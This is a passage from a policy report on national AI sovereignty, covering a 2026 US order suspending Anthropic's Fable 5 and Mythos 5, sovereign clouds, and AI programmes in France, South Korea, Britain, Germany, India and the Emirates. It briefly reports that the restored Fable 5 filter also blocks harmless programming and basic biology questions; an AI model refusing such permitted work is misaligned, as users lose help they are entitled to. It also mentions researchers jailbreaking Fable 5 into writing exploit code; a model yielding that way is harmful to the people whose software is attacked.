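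If the company decides, it can refuse at once, and it may understand the model's errors better than the lawyers do. But it answers to its owners, and its judgement can change with its management or finances. Google, for example, now accepts work it once renounced. A company's refusal may not stop the search either, because the agency can turn to a competitor, as the Pentagon did within hours after Anthropic refused.

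If the executive decides, elected leaders take responsibility and can act quickly in an emergency. That works well for battlefield decisions, where nobody wants to have to consult a supplier. It works badly for searching records about protesters, because the officials who want the search would also judge whether it was acceptable, probably in secret, and the protesters might never find out. The treatment of Anthropic also shows how an administration can combine its power to choose suppliers with its power to punish them, and other companies will consider that before objecting.

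Courts are more independent, but they generally act after the event and only when someone brings a case. The protesters could not sue over a search they did not know about. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did. Because they apply existing law, they are much better placed to protect a company's right to refuse than to decide whether the refusal was wise. Judge Lin could rule that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but she declined to say whether Anthropic's limits were right.

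Congress has the best claim to set the general rule, since it can debate the question in public and bind both the agencies and the companies. But it may act too slowly, or write a rule that the next generation of models makes irrelevant. Until it acts, a use will often count as lawful only because no old statute forbids it.

The case for letting companies set limits is therefore strongest while the law has gaps, and weakens as Congress fills them. In the meantime, a supplier should be able to state openly what it will not sell, and an agency that dislikes the terms should be able to buy elsewhere. Neither step requires a supply-chain-risk designation. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, though, a supplier that states its limits openly gives the secretary grounds to designate it a supply-chain risk.

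## What the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models showed about dependence

In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Less than four months later it told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of them. Advocates of sovereign AI had warned that Washington could cut off foreign users, and the episode is the clearest test of that warning so far.

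### The order and the reasons for it

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for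 everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Dario Amodei had refused. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘미토스 수출통제’ AI 장벽 세운 미국…사이버보안 공동 대응 막힌 한국* relays Sacks's account and a Politico report that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, tried to persuade Amodei by phone the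 day before the order.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. It wrote that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with a transparent procedure. In Anthropic's own later tests, eight other models, some of them older and much weaker, all reproduced the code that had alarmed officials. The company also reported that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered Anthropic's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

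A ban by nationality is an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the flaw too. The ban makes more sense if officials were also worried about which foreigners had the model. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* summarises a WIRED report that the White House had already made Anthropic cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean Glasswing member, over alleged links to China, which the company denies. Officials may also have chosen export controls because they could impose them within a day of Amodei's refusal.

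### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

The restored Fable 5 was more restrictive. Anthropic admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its newly trained filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, also stops more harmless programming requests. Within days, some users complained about this and about new blocks on basic biology questions. Anthropic also promised American officials earlier access to new models, a large allocation of compute for testing, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Customers in Lyon or Seoul therefore got back a product whose new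 limits Anthropic had agreed with the American government.

Switching to another American company might not have helped Anthropic's customers for long. OpenAI had to give the US government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. An unnamed cyber lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* feared that developers would stop volunteering their models for official tests if the results could lead to a ban. Anthropic instead volunteered more. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of another shutdown would have worried investors.

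Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for access than Fable 5's ordinary users. Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, before the order. They then spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with it, and the American restrictions complicated the talks. The order cannot explain the whole delay, since the talks were already difficult. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, but Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI safety institute did not get it either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. ENISA did have a second supplier by then, as it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude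 Mythos 5* (2026).

### Who lost what

The damage was small for most customers. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, new sessions opened on an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error message and requests from other companies' software failed. The research firm Gartner judged the immediate impact limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and few organisations had built anything on it. Forrester's *Total Recall* reached the same conclusion but warned that the next suspension might be worse.

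Two public bodies lost something they were using or about to use. Stockopedia's *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* reported that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which helps protect South Korean networks, had joined Project Glasswing at the start of June. KISA lost Mythos about ten days later, too soon to have done much with it. The science ministry said it was calmly establishing the facts and discussing a response with the national security office.

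Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though one of them thought analysts could still use earlier versions under older agreements. The order was meant to keep the model from foreigners, but it interrupted the US government's own work. This suggests haste and makes the suspension poor evidence that Washington wanted to pressure its allies.

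KISA and the NSA both lost a specialised tool for finding software flaws, which is much less serious than losing a system that pays pensions or schedules operations. The suspension lasted less than three weeks, and every other Claude model stayed available, as did those of Anthropic's competitors. It therefore doesn't show what would happen to a ministry that had reorganised its work around a model for two years and then lost it and every American alternative at once. A ban on Opus 4.8 would have been a much harder test. The order did show that the US government can remove a commercial model from allied countries within hours, without warning them, and that an American company will comply before disputing the order.

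### Lessons that Europe and South Korea drew

The European Commission responded the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the suspension underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas*. Earlier that month the Commission had proposed laws to support European cloud companies and secure chip supplies, so the episode strengthened its case for an existing policy. Regnier added that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. On 15 June the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). She was asking Washington to treat allies differently from China, which the order had not done.

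Austria's state secretary Alexander Pröll proposed bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU, and wrote on LinkedIn that Europe should offer the company legal certainty, market access and capital. In a letter to Virkkunen, he praised Anthropic for putting safety before speed and argued that Europe would set the company free. The letter asks only for a review, and The Decoder thinks the Commission is unlikely to act on it. It also doubts that Anthropic would come, because the company is deeply patriotic and President Trump tends to retaliate.

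Moving Anthropic's headquarters to Vienna might not have solved the problem, because export controls can still apply to a technology after it crosses a border. When the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped supplying it, and firms in allied countries also had to obey American rules (The Dong-Ilbo, *Who controls access to AI?*, 2026). A model that Anthropic had developed in California could well remain under American control after the move.

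The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, concluded from the suspension that the country should rely less on foreign models that it reaches over the internet, spread its use over several models from more than one country, and make itself indispensable to the AI industry, as the Netherlands has done with ASML's chip-making machines. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, also reported calls for South Korea to use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. However, Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the country's big chipmakers, were members of Project Glasswing and lost Mythos along with everyone else, and the Dutch lost access too. Being indispensable may help a country negotiate an exemption in advance, but it did not protect anyone from the June order, which was sent by letter on a Friday afternoon.

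Lee Hae-min, a South Korean member of parliament who used to work at Google, suggested that the state have its own model for top-secret work and for training specialists, while industry continues to choose among competing suppliers. This narrower response fits the evidence from June better than replacing foreign models everywhere, because security agencies suffered most.

### What a sovereign cloud protects

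Many governments hope to avoid choosing between foreign and domestic AI by buying a "sovereign cloud", a version of an American company's cloud service with extra local control. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell these services, and Meinhardt and colleagues sort them by who runs the machines.

In a supplier-run cloud, the American company owns and operates everything and adds software controls that keep data inside the region. Microsoft and Amazon promise to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law. They also promise to fight any suspension in court, but that would have been little help in June, because the order took effect immediately and a court case may take months.

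In a partner-run cloud, a local company operates the American technology and controls access to it. French examples include S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Bleu, which French telecoms and IT companies built on Microsoft's. Both are seeking SecNumCloud certification, France's highest standard for cloud security, which keeps data under European law. Amazon's European cloud gives less legal protection because Amazon owns it.

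The third kind is the disconnected, or air-gapped, cloud. Amazon has built one for Britain's intelligence agencies, and a Malaysian company, DNeX, operates systems based on Google's. These should keep working through a cut-off. But Meinhardt and colleagues cite research suggesting that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a "kill switch" because their systems are so closely tied to American suppliers.

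All three kinds cost more than an ordinary cloud and are harder to run. They protect a model only if it runs inside them. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, and in June it had to withdraw Fable 5 from their clouds too. A ministry whose sovereign cloud only passed requests on to Fable 5 would have lost access to it that evening.

### One ministry, four options

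Suppose a labour ministry wants a model to summarise benefit claims, which contain medical and financial records. It could use a foreign model over the internet, run a foreign model in a sovereign cloud, run an open-weight model on its own machines, or use a model that a domestic company trained from scratch and runs in the country. The table shows how each option would be affected if a foreign government banned access, updates or chip exports, or demanded the data.

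| Option | Ban on access | Ban on updates | Ban on chips | Legal demand for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model over the internet | Nothing; service stops that day | Older versions, while the supplier still offers them | Almost everything, since the chips are abroad | The supplier must hand over what it stores |
| Foreign model in a sovereign cloud | Nothing if the supplier runs it; an installed copy if it is disconnected | The installed version, which ages | Existing service, with no room to grow | Weak protection if the supplier runs it; better if a local firm does; best if disconnected |
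| Open-weight model on own machines | Everything | The copy, which staff can adapt | Existing service, with no room to grow | No foreign supplier holds the files |
| Home-trained model, run at home | Everything | Everything, if the developer can afford a successor | The current model, but probably not its successor | No foreign supplier holds the files |

Renting a model over the internet is the option most vulnerable to a ban on access and least vulnerable to a ban on chips. A government that fears losing Nvidia's chips more than it fears losing Claude therefore has a reason to keep renting, at least for work that can be interrupted. A home-trained model is instead vulnerable to a ban on chips. The domestic company could keep running its model for the ministry on the chips it has, but training a better one takes far more, so a long ban would leave the ministry with an increasingly outdated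 model.

In June, ordinary users lost the newest model but kept the previous one, so the suspension was closer to a ban on updates than to a full ban on access. A ministry that had deliberately stayed on Opus 4.8 would have noticed no change, but a working system could have failed if its software automatically adopted each new Claude model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for this kind of connection and warned that a substitute model may need its own checks before staff can use it. For the labour ministry, that means testing the fallback on old claims now, because it would not have time to do so during a cut-off.

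The partner-run cloud is the hardest case to judge under a ban on access. Local staff could keep the model running if its weights were stored on their machines. But the American supplier would stop providing support and security fixes, and might tell its partner that continuing to use the model broke their contract, forcing the partner to choose between its government and its supplier.

Legal demands matter most for this ministry because its claims contain medical details. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic would therefore hold a month of claims, which American courts could compel it to hand over. The ministry can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own server, even if the model is American or Chinese. Switching to a domestic model does not solve the problem if its developer rents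 space in an American company's data centre.

The labour ministry could reasonably choose the open-weight model, since summarising claims does not need the best model, and use foreign services for work without personal data. That choice is harder for KISA, because an agency defending a country's networks needs to find software flaws before an attacker with a similar model does. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws. An older model on KISA's own machines would keep running through any ban, but it might miss a serious flaw.

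## How national AI programmes compare outside the United States and China

France, Germany, Britain, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates all want some protection against losing access to foreign AI, but they fund different things. South Korea pays companies to train models at home, and France buys from a home company that already does. Britain and Germany mostly run American products on machines inside their borders. India subsidises chips, and the Emirates host American data centres and publish their own open models. The programmes are easiest to compare by who trains the models, who owns the compute, what the state buys and what the armed forces use.

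### France and Mistral

Mistral trains large models mostly with private money, so the French state can act as a customer. The armed forces ministry deals with the company through its defence AI agency, AMIAD. The ministry says AMIAD signed a memorandum of understanding with Mistral in March 2025, at an event where the minister also announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique.

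The contract followed nine months later. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* dates the formal notice to 16 December 2025 and the public announcement to 8 January 2026. The contract is a three-year framework agreement, so the orders come later.

Besides the army, navy and air force, the agreement covers the ministry's directorates and services and several affiliated bodies, according to Marchandon's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The affiliated bodies include the aerospace research office, the navy's hydrographic service and the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. All of these organisations can order models, assistants and document-processing tools, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026).

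The tools run on the ministry's own premises or in a private cloud. Marchandon quotes a statement promising deployment "on France's own infrastructure", which would protect the ministry against most of what went wrong in June 2026. But the infrastructure is not wholly French. The telecoms company Orange and the American manufacturer HPE built Asgard, the ministry's classified AI supercomputer, which uses Nvidia chips.

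It is harder to establish what the forces actually use. Army Recognition's headline describes France as deploying Mistral across the military, but the agreement gives the bodies it covers a right to order, which does not show that staff already have the tools. In April 2026 Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) described joint research on robotics, automation, embedded systems and models that handle both images and text. It also mentioned the "industrialization of key products", which suggests that some were moving from prototype to regular service. A cautious reading is that French forces had wide access and a research programme by the spring, but probably much less daily use than the Pentagon had of GenAI.mil.

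On 19 June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest". The ministry's press release, *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), justifies this by the need to be ready for a possible high-intensity war by 2030. The declaration came one week after Washington's order against Anthropic, but this may be a coincidence, since ministries rarely prepare such a step in a week. EU law normally makes governments open large contracts to bidders from every member state, but Article 346 of the EU's treaty lets a state protect the essential interests of its security when it buys military equipment. Vautrin's label therefore probably makes it easier to award defence AI contracts to a French company such as Mistral without an open competition. If so, France can buy faster but loses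 its main way of finding out whether Mistral's offer is the best one.

The French civil service has been more tentative. Under the Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025), the state's digital directorate and Mistral agreed to test Mistral's proprietary models in several government products until June 2026. The state therefore depends on Mistral's continued cooperation and solvency, but for most French officials the main purpose is to use a supplier that is subject to French courts.

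Mistral's newest model, Large 4, shows how a "home-built" model can mix domestic and foreign elements. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch in its own European data centres, on data in more than 160 languages, using 3,800 Nvidia chips. Mistral published the weights on 29 October. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that a compressed version runs on four Nvidia data-centre chips, few enough for almost any ministry to buy, and that Microsoft was the first cloud company to offer the model. A French official who uses Large 4 through Microsoft relies on an American supplier for a European model, but a ministry can avoid this by running the model on its own server.

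### South Korea's contest

South Korea is the only one of the six where the state judges who should build its models. The science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 and set a target of at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, gave them access to chips, and planned to eliminate some of them in rounds until two remained. In each of the first two rounds, a team could earn up to 40 points from standard tests, 35 from a panel of experts and 25 from users.

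The contest required teams to train their models from scratch. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that in the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, because it had adapted existing foreign models. NC AI was also eliminated. LG AI Research led in all three categories and advanced with SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

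The ministry had meant to keep four teams, so it gave firms a second chance to fill the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, declined, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). An industry insider told the paper that many firms saw little return for the risk. Motif Technologies, a small company, eventually took the place.

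Motif then built the model that did best on independent tests, but the ministry still eliminated the team. In August its Motif 3 scored 47 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that this made it tenth in the world and the best from outside the United States and China. Motif asked for the detailed scores, the other teams agreed, and the ministry published them on 27 August. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, list them by team. The last column adds each model's score on the independent index.

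| Team | Tests (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total | Independent index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | 35 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | 37 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | 31 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | 47 |

*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif's formal objection focused on how the ministry converted index scores into points. The index counted for 25 of the 40 test points, and the ministry scaled scores against a perfect 100, which no model comes near. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index therefore shrank to about four test points.

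The choice of formula decided which team was eliminated. If the ministry had given the best of the four models all 25 points and scaled the others against it, Motif's total would have been about 79 and LG's about 78, so LG would have been eliminated. Neither formula is obviously right. The ministry had agreed its criteria with the teams in advance, and a country that wants factories and government offices to use its model has good reason to ask users what they think. But Motif also asked whether the users knew whose model they were trying, which matters when one contestant is much better known than another.

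Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wondered in August whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI trends change every three to six months. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes a reply from Han Dong-hoon, an independent opposition member of parliament, who wrote that American and Chinese AI had also been advancing when the contest began and that "what was lacking was our strategy."

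One weakness of South Korea's programme was its scale. In the second half of 2026, each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry values this at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, or 120 billion won in total, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Mistral used almost four times as many chips as each team gets, of a newer type, for a single model.

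South Korea's government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) from March 2027 in a second programme to build a frontier model, with a far bigger budget than the first. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state would take a share in the venture, and private investors would have to match its money.

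Officials first considered giving this job to the contest's two winners, but chose a new, open competition instead. Bae told parliament on 23 October that they dropped the idea because raising a firm's support from 1,000 chips to 10,000 would look like favouritism, according to the Korean news agency Newspim. The contest will still pick its two winners in February 2027, and they may get some advantage in the new programme. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, asks in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, why anyone would use the winners' models once a better Korean one existed. Bae answers that much industrial work needs a cheap, fast and specialised model more than a huge one. He is right about industry, but foreign developers also give away cheap, specialised models, so his answer does not settle whether the state should pay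 for them.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, has lowered the target. He calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with America's richest companies, and thinks Korea can come close to China's best open models instead, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*. This target is sensible, but a Korean equivalent would add little capability because anyone can already download China's best open models. The $3.5 billion would instead protect Korea against two risks, that Chinese developers stop publishing their weights and that a Korean agency cannot trust a Chinese model with sensitive work. An agency facing the second risk could also use Mistral's or Amazon's weights.

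Koreans will get access to domestic AI models through "AI for all", a free public service due to open on 15 December. Three groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, have built versions of the service. The versions combine a chatbot with agents that connect to government systems, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). One version works by phone call and text message, and another through the television, which should help people who wouldn't use a chatbot.

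In South Korea, the state created demand for domestic models by decree. At least half of each service's model use must come from the group's own Korean-trained models and another 30 per cent from other Korean developers. Foreign models can make up at most 20 per cent, which the government will not fund. The project's developers hope for 5 million users a month, according to Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'*, which also reports that about 23 million Koreans have used generative AI, 21 million of them on free versions. The target is a little over a fifth of those users. Because they can keep using the free version of ChatGPT, the monthly count will test whether the domestic models are good enough in a way that an expert panel cannot.

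### How far behind the home-built models are

National AI programmes outside the United States and China are far behind frontier models on the best current measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, which relays a report in the Korean paper The Elec, gives the index's scores for 2 December. The Mistral figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* and date from late October, when the index was in a slightly earlier edition.

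| Model | Developer | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | 66 |
| Ergo (open-weight) | Amazon, United States | 38 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open-weight) | Mistral, France | 26 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 14 |
| Mi:dm K 3.0 Pro | KT, South Korea | 11 |
| A.X-K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (open-weight) | Mistral, France | 5 |
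| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research, South Korea | 8 |

Seoul's original target of 95 per cent would now require a score of about 63, but the best Korean model on the list scores 14. Mistral's flagship scores considerably higher than the Korean model, but its mid-sized model does not. French officials have been testing the mid-sized line, Mistral Medium.

For some purposes, the scores make the gap look larger than it is, since few ministries need a model that can do research-level physics. The index does not measure usefulness, and a score depends heavily on how hard the tests are. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported a score of 38 for Large 4 in early October, when Artificial Analysis used an older edition of the index. The preview version available then scores 25 on the newer, harder tests. Motif's 47 in August also comes from an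 older edition, so it is not comparable with the 66.

Language is a weaker explanation for the Korean model's results than it appears. Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily English, which could hide the strengths of a model built for Koreans. But LG's own technical report on an earlier K-EXAONE put it below the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen on specialist knowledge in Korean, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. LG says that its next version, K-EXAONE 2.5, is more than 70 per cent better across 24 measures, based on its own tests.

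Some Korean models are also slow, and a public service pays for every minute of computing. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 took an average of 50 minutes per task on the index, compared with 6.8 minutes for similarly priced models. KT's model generated nearly four times as much text on the same tests as a typical model of its class. The government has nonetheless said that "AI for all" will reach 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services. That could be true of everyday questions, which many models now answer well, and the programme's services may send some hard ones to a foreign model. An industry source quoted by ITHome asked the government to publish which models it had compared and how, and until it does, the 90 per cent figure means little.

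India's and the Emirates' models are harder to compare because the current index has no score for them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested two models from the Indian start-up Sarvam in April, both scored below zero on a test of factual knowledge because they so often made up answers instead of admitting they didn't know. K2 Think V2, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, shares the top score of 89 on Artificial Analysis' separate index of openness because its developers published their data and methods as well as the weights. This openness makes the model valuable to researchers but is not evidence for or against a ministry using it.

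Counts of the officials and soldiers who use domestic models are even scarcer. Figures for France's forces comparable to the Pentagon's for GenAI.mil are hard to find, and South Korea's 5 million is the number it hopes to reach with a service that has not opened. Governments readily publish budgets and chip counts because they know those figures on the day of the announcement, but a count of users would be better evidence of whether a programme worked.

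### Britain, Germany, India and the Emirates

Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI laboratory, is based in London but has an American owner. The government rejected "BritGPT", a proposed national language model, and has concentrated on compute and access instead. It paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, which British researchers can use. It buys AI and cloud services from American companies. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google for a cloud under British control, and the next month the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 staff to use ChatGPT, with their data stored in Britain. The intelligence agencies already use an air-gapped cloud that Amazon built for them.

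German ministers talk more about industrial independence than British ones do, but the two governments' purchases look similar. Aleph Alpha, the start-up that many Germans once expected to rival OpenAI, stopped competing on large general-purpose models in 2024. Germany's public sector is better equipped. The EU and German governments shared the cost of JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich with about 24,000 Nvidia chips that opened in September 2025. Scientists and companies can train models on it, but they share it with many other users.

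In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", which would offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos, an SAP subsidiary whose cloud uses Microsoft's technology. Local staff would run the service under German law, but it would depend on continued supply from OpenAI and Microsoft, both American companies. The armed forces' IT provider, BWI, took a similar but more isolated approach in May 2025, when it ordered an air-gapped cloud from Google.

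India has a much smaller budget per head than any of the others and spends much of it on subsidising computing power, which its start-ups can least afford. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, over five years. Private data centres own the subsidised chips and rent them out. In 2025 the mission allotted 4,096 of them to Sarvam AI, about four times what each Korean team gets. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says the company trained both models from scratch on these chips, entirely in India, and then published them for anyone to use.

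The models are small by current standards and did poorly on the April test, but they suit other work. A document from India's Press Information Bureau presents Sarvam's products for translating documents, dubbing video and running compact models on devices with limited computing power. For a government that serves citizens in 22 official languages, a cheap model that handles most of them may be worth more than an expensive one that can prove theorems.

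The United Arab Emirates trains models in state-backed institutes, including the Falcon series and K2, and gives most of them away. It is investing more heavily in hosting. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the ruling family, is building the campus that OpenAI will use. The emirate of Abu Dhabi also set aside 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) for 2025 to 2027 to run its administration on AI, and gave much of the cloud work to Microsoft and G42.

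### The EU as rule-maker and buyer

France and Germany, two of the six countries, buy under EU law, which has limited reach in defence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the French military can buy from Mistral without meeting rules that would bind a French hospital. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can also exempt the purchase from open bidding. French and German forces therefore buy on national terms, and Mistral has no automatic advantage in Germany.

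The EU is moving from neutrality towards preference among suppliers in civilian purchasing, starting with its own institutions. In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to provide them with cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. It scored bidders on eight aspects of sovereignty, including which courts have power over them, where their components come from and who can operate the system. This is better than asking for a "European" supplier because officials must specify which dependencies concern them. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would introduce similar tests for purchases by public bodies across the EU.

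The cybersecurity agency ENISA has ended up with the most diverse set of suppliers, though no rule required it to. It works with Mistral Large 4 as well as testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Lautier. Large 4 did better on a test of cyber skills than on the general index, so it could cover part of the work if Washington cut off access to the American models.

### Which differences the governments chose

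| | Who trains models | Who owns the compute | What the state buys | What the armed forces use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a private company | Mistral, cloud companies and the state | Trials of Mistral's models | Mistral, on French infrastructure |
| Germany | No large general-purpose developer | Public supercomputers, private data centres | OpenAI's models through SAP | An air-gapped Google cloud, on order |
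| Britain | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | The state, private firms and foreign partners | ChatGPT and other American services | Google and Amazon clouds under local control |
| South Korea | Firms that the state selects | Mostly private, with state-funded chips | "AI for all", at least 80 per cent Korean models | Little public detail |
| India | Start-ups with subsidised compute | Private data centres | Chip time and language tools | Little public detail |
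| UAE | State-backed institutes | G42 and foreign partners | Microsoft's cloud with G42 | Little public detail |
| EU | Consortia such as EUROPA | Shared public supercomputers | Cloud scored for sovereignty, several models | National governments decide |

Government choices explain more of the differences in this table than governments like to admit. South Korea could have had a useful model sooner by keeping Naver's adapted one, but it decided that a model counts as Korean only if Koreans trained it from scratch. Britain could have afforded a national model on the Korean scale but chose to spend on research computers and subscriptions to American AI services. France chose to concentrate its defence orders on one supplier, but it could do so only because Mistral existed, which no ministry had planned.

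Funding limits how ambitious these programmes can be. South Korea's $3.5 billion is the boldest state investment in a single model among the six, but it equals about 5 per cent of the bills Anthropic alone must pay over the next 12 months. Matching private funds would bring it to roughly a tenth. This is why Ryu aims for the level of China's open models, and why India, with less to spend, has not announced a comparable target.

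Germany and the United Arab Emirates differ most clearly in power supply. Germany has engineers, industrial customers and a large public supercomputer, but it is short of electricity. The Emirates have cheap energy and a small population, so they sell energy and import skills. Neither government could gain the other's advantages within this decade.

Alliance with the United States matters most for the supply of chips. All six countries rely on Nvidia chips, and therefore on American export policy, including South Korea, whose factories make much of the memory in those chips. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, on a domestic alternative, but the budget for frontier AI still goes to Nvidia. The US government had to approve the Emirates' chips one deal at a time, while France and Britain have mostly been able to order theirs like any other customer.

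## How China joins commercial AI to the state and the army

Advocates of building AI around defence want American AI companies to work more closely with the state, partly because they believe Chinese companies already do. China's military-civil fusion policy is meant to bring this about. But the companies behind the country's best-known models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, compete for ordinary customers, and the armed forces seem mostly to adapt what those companies have already made.

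### Military-civil fusion

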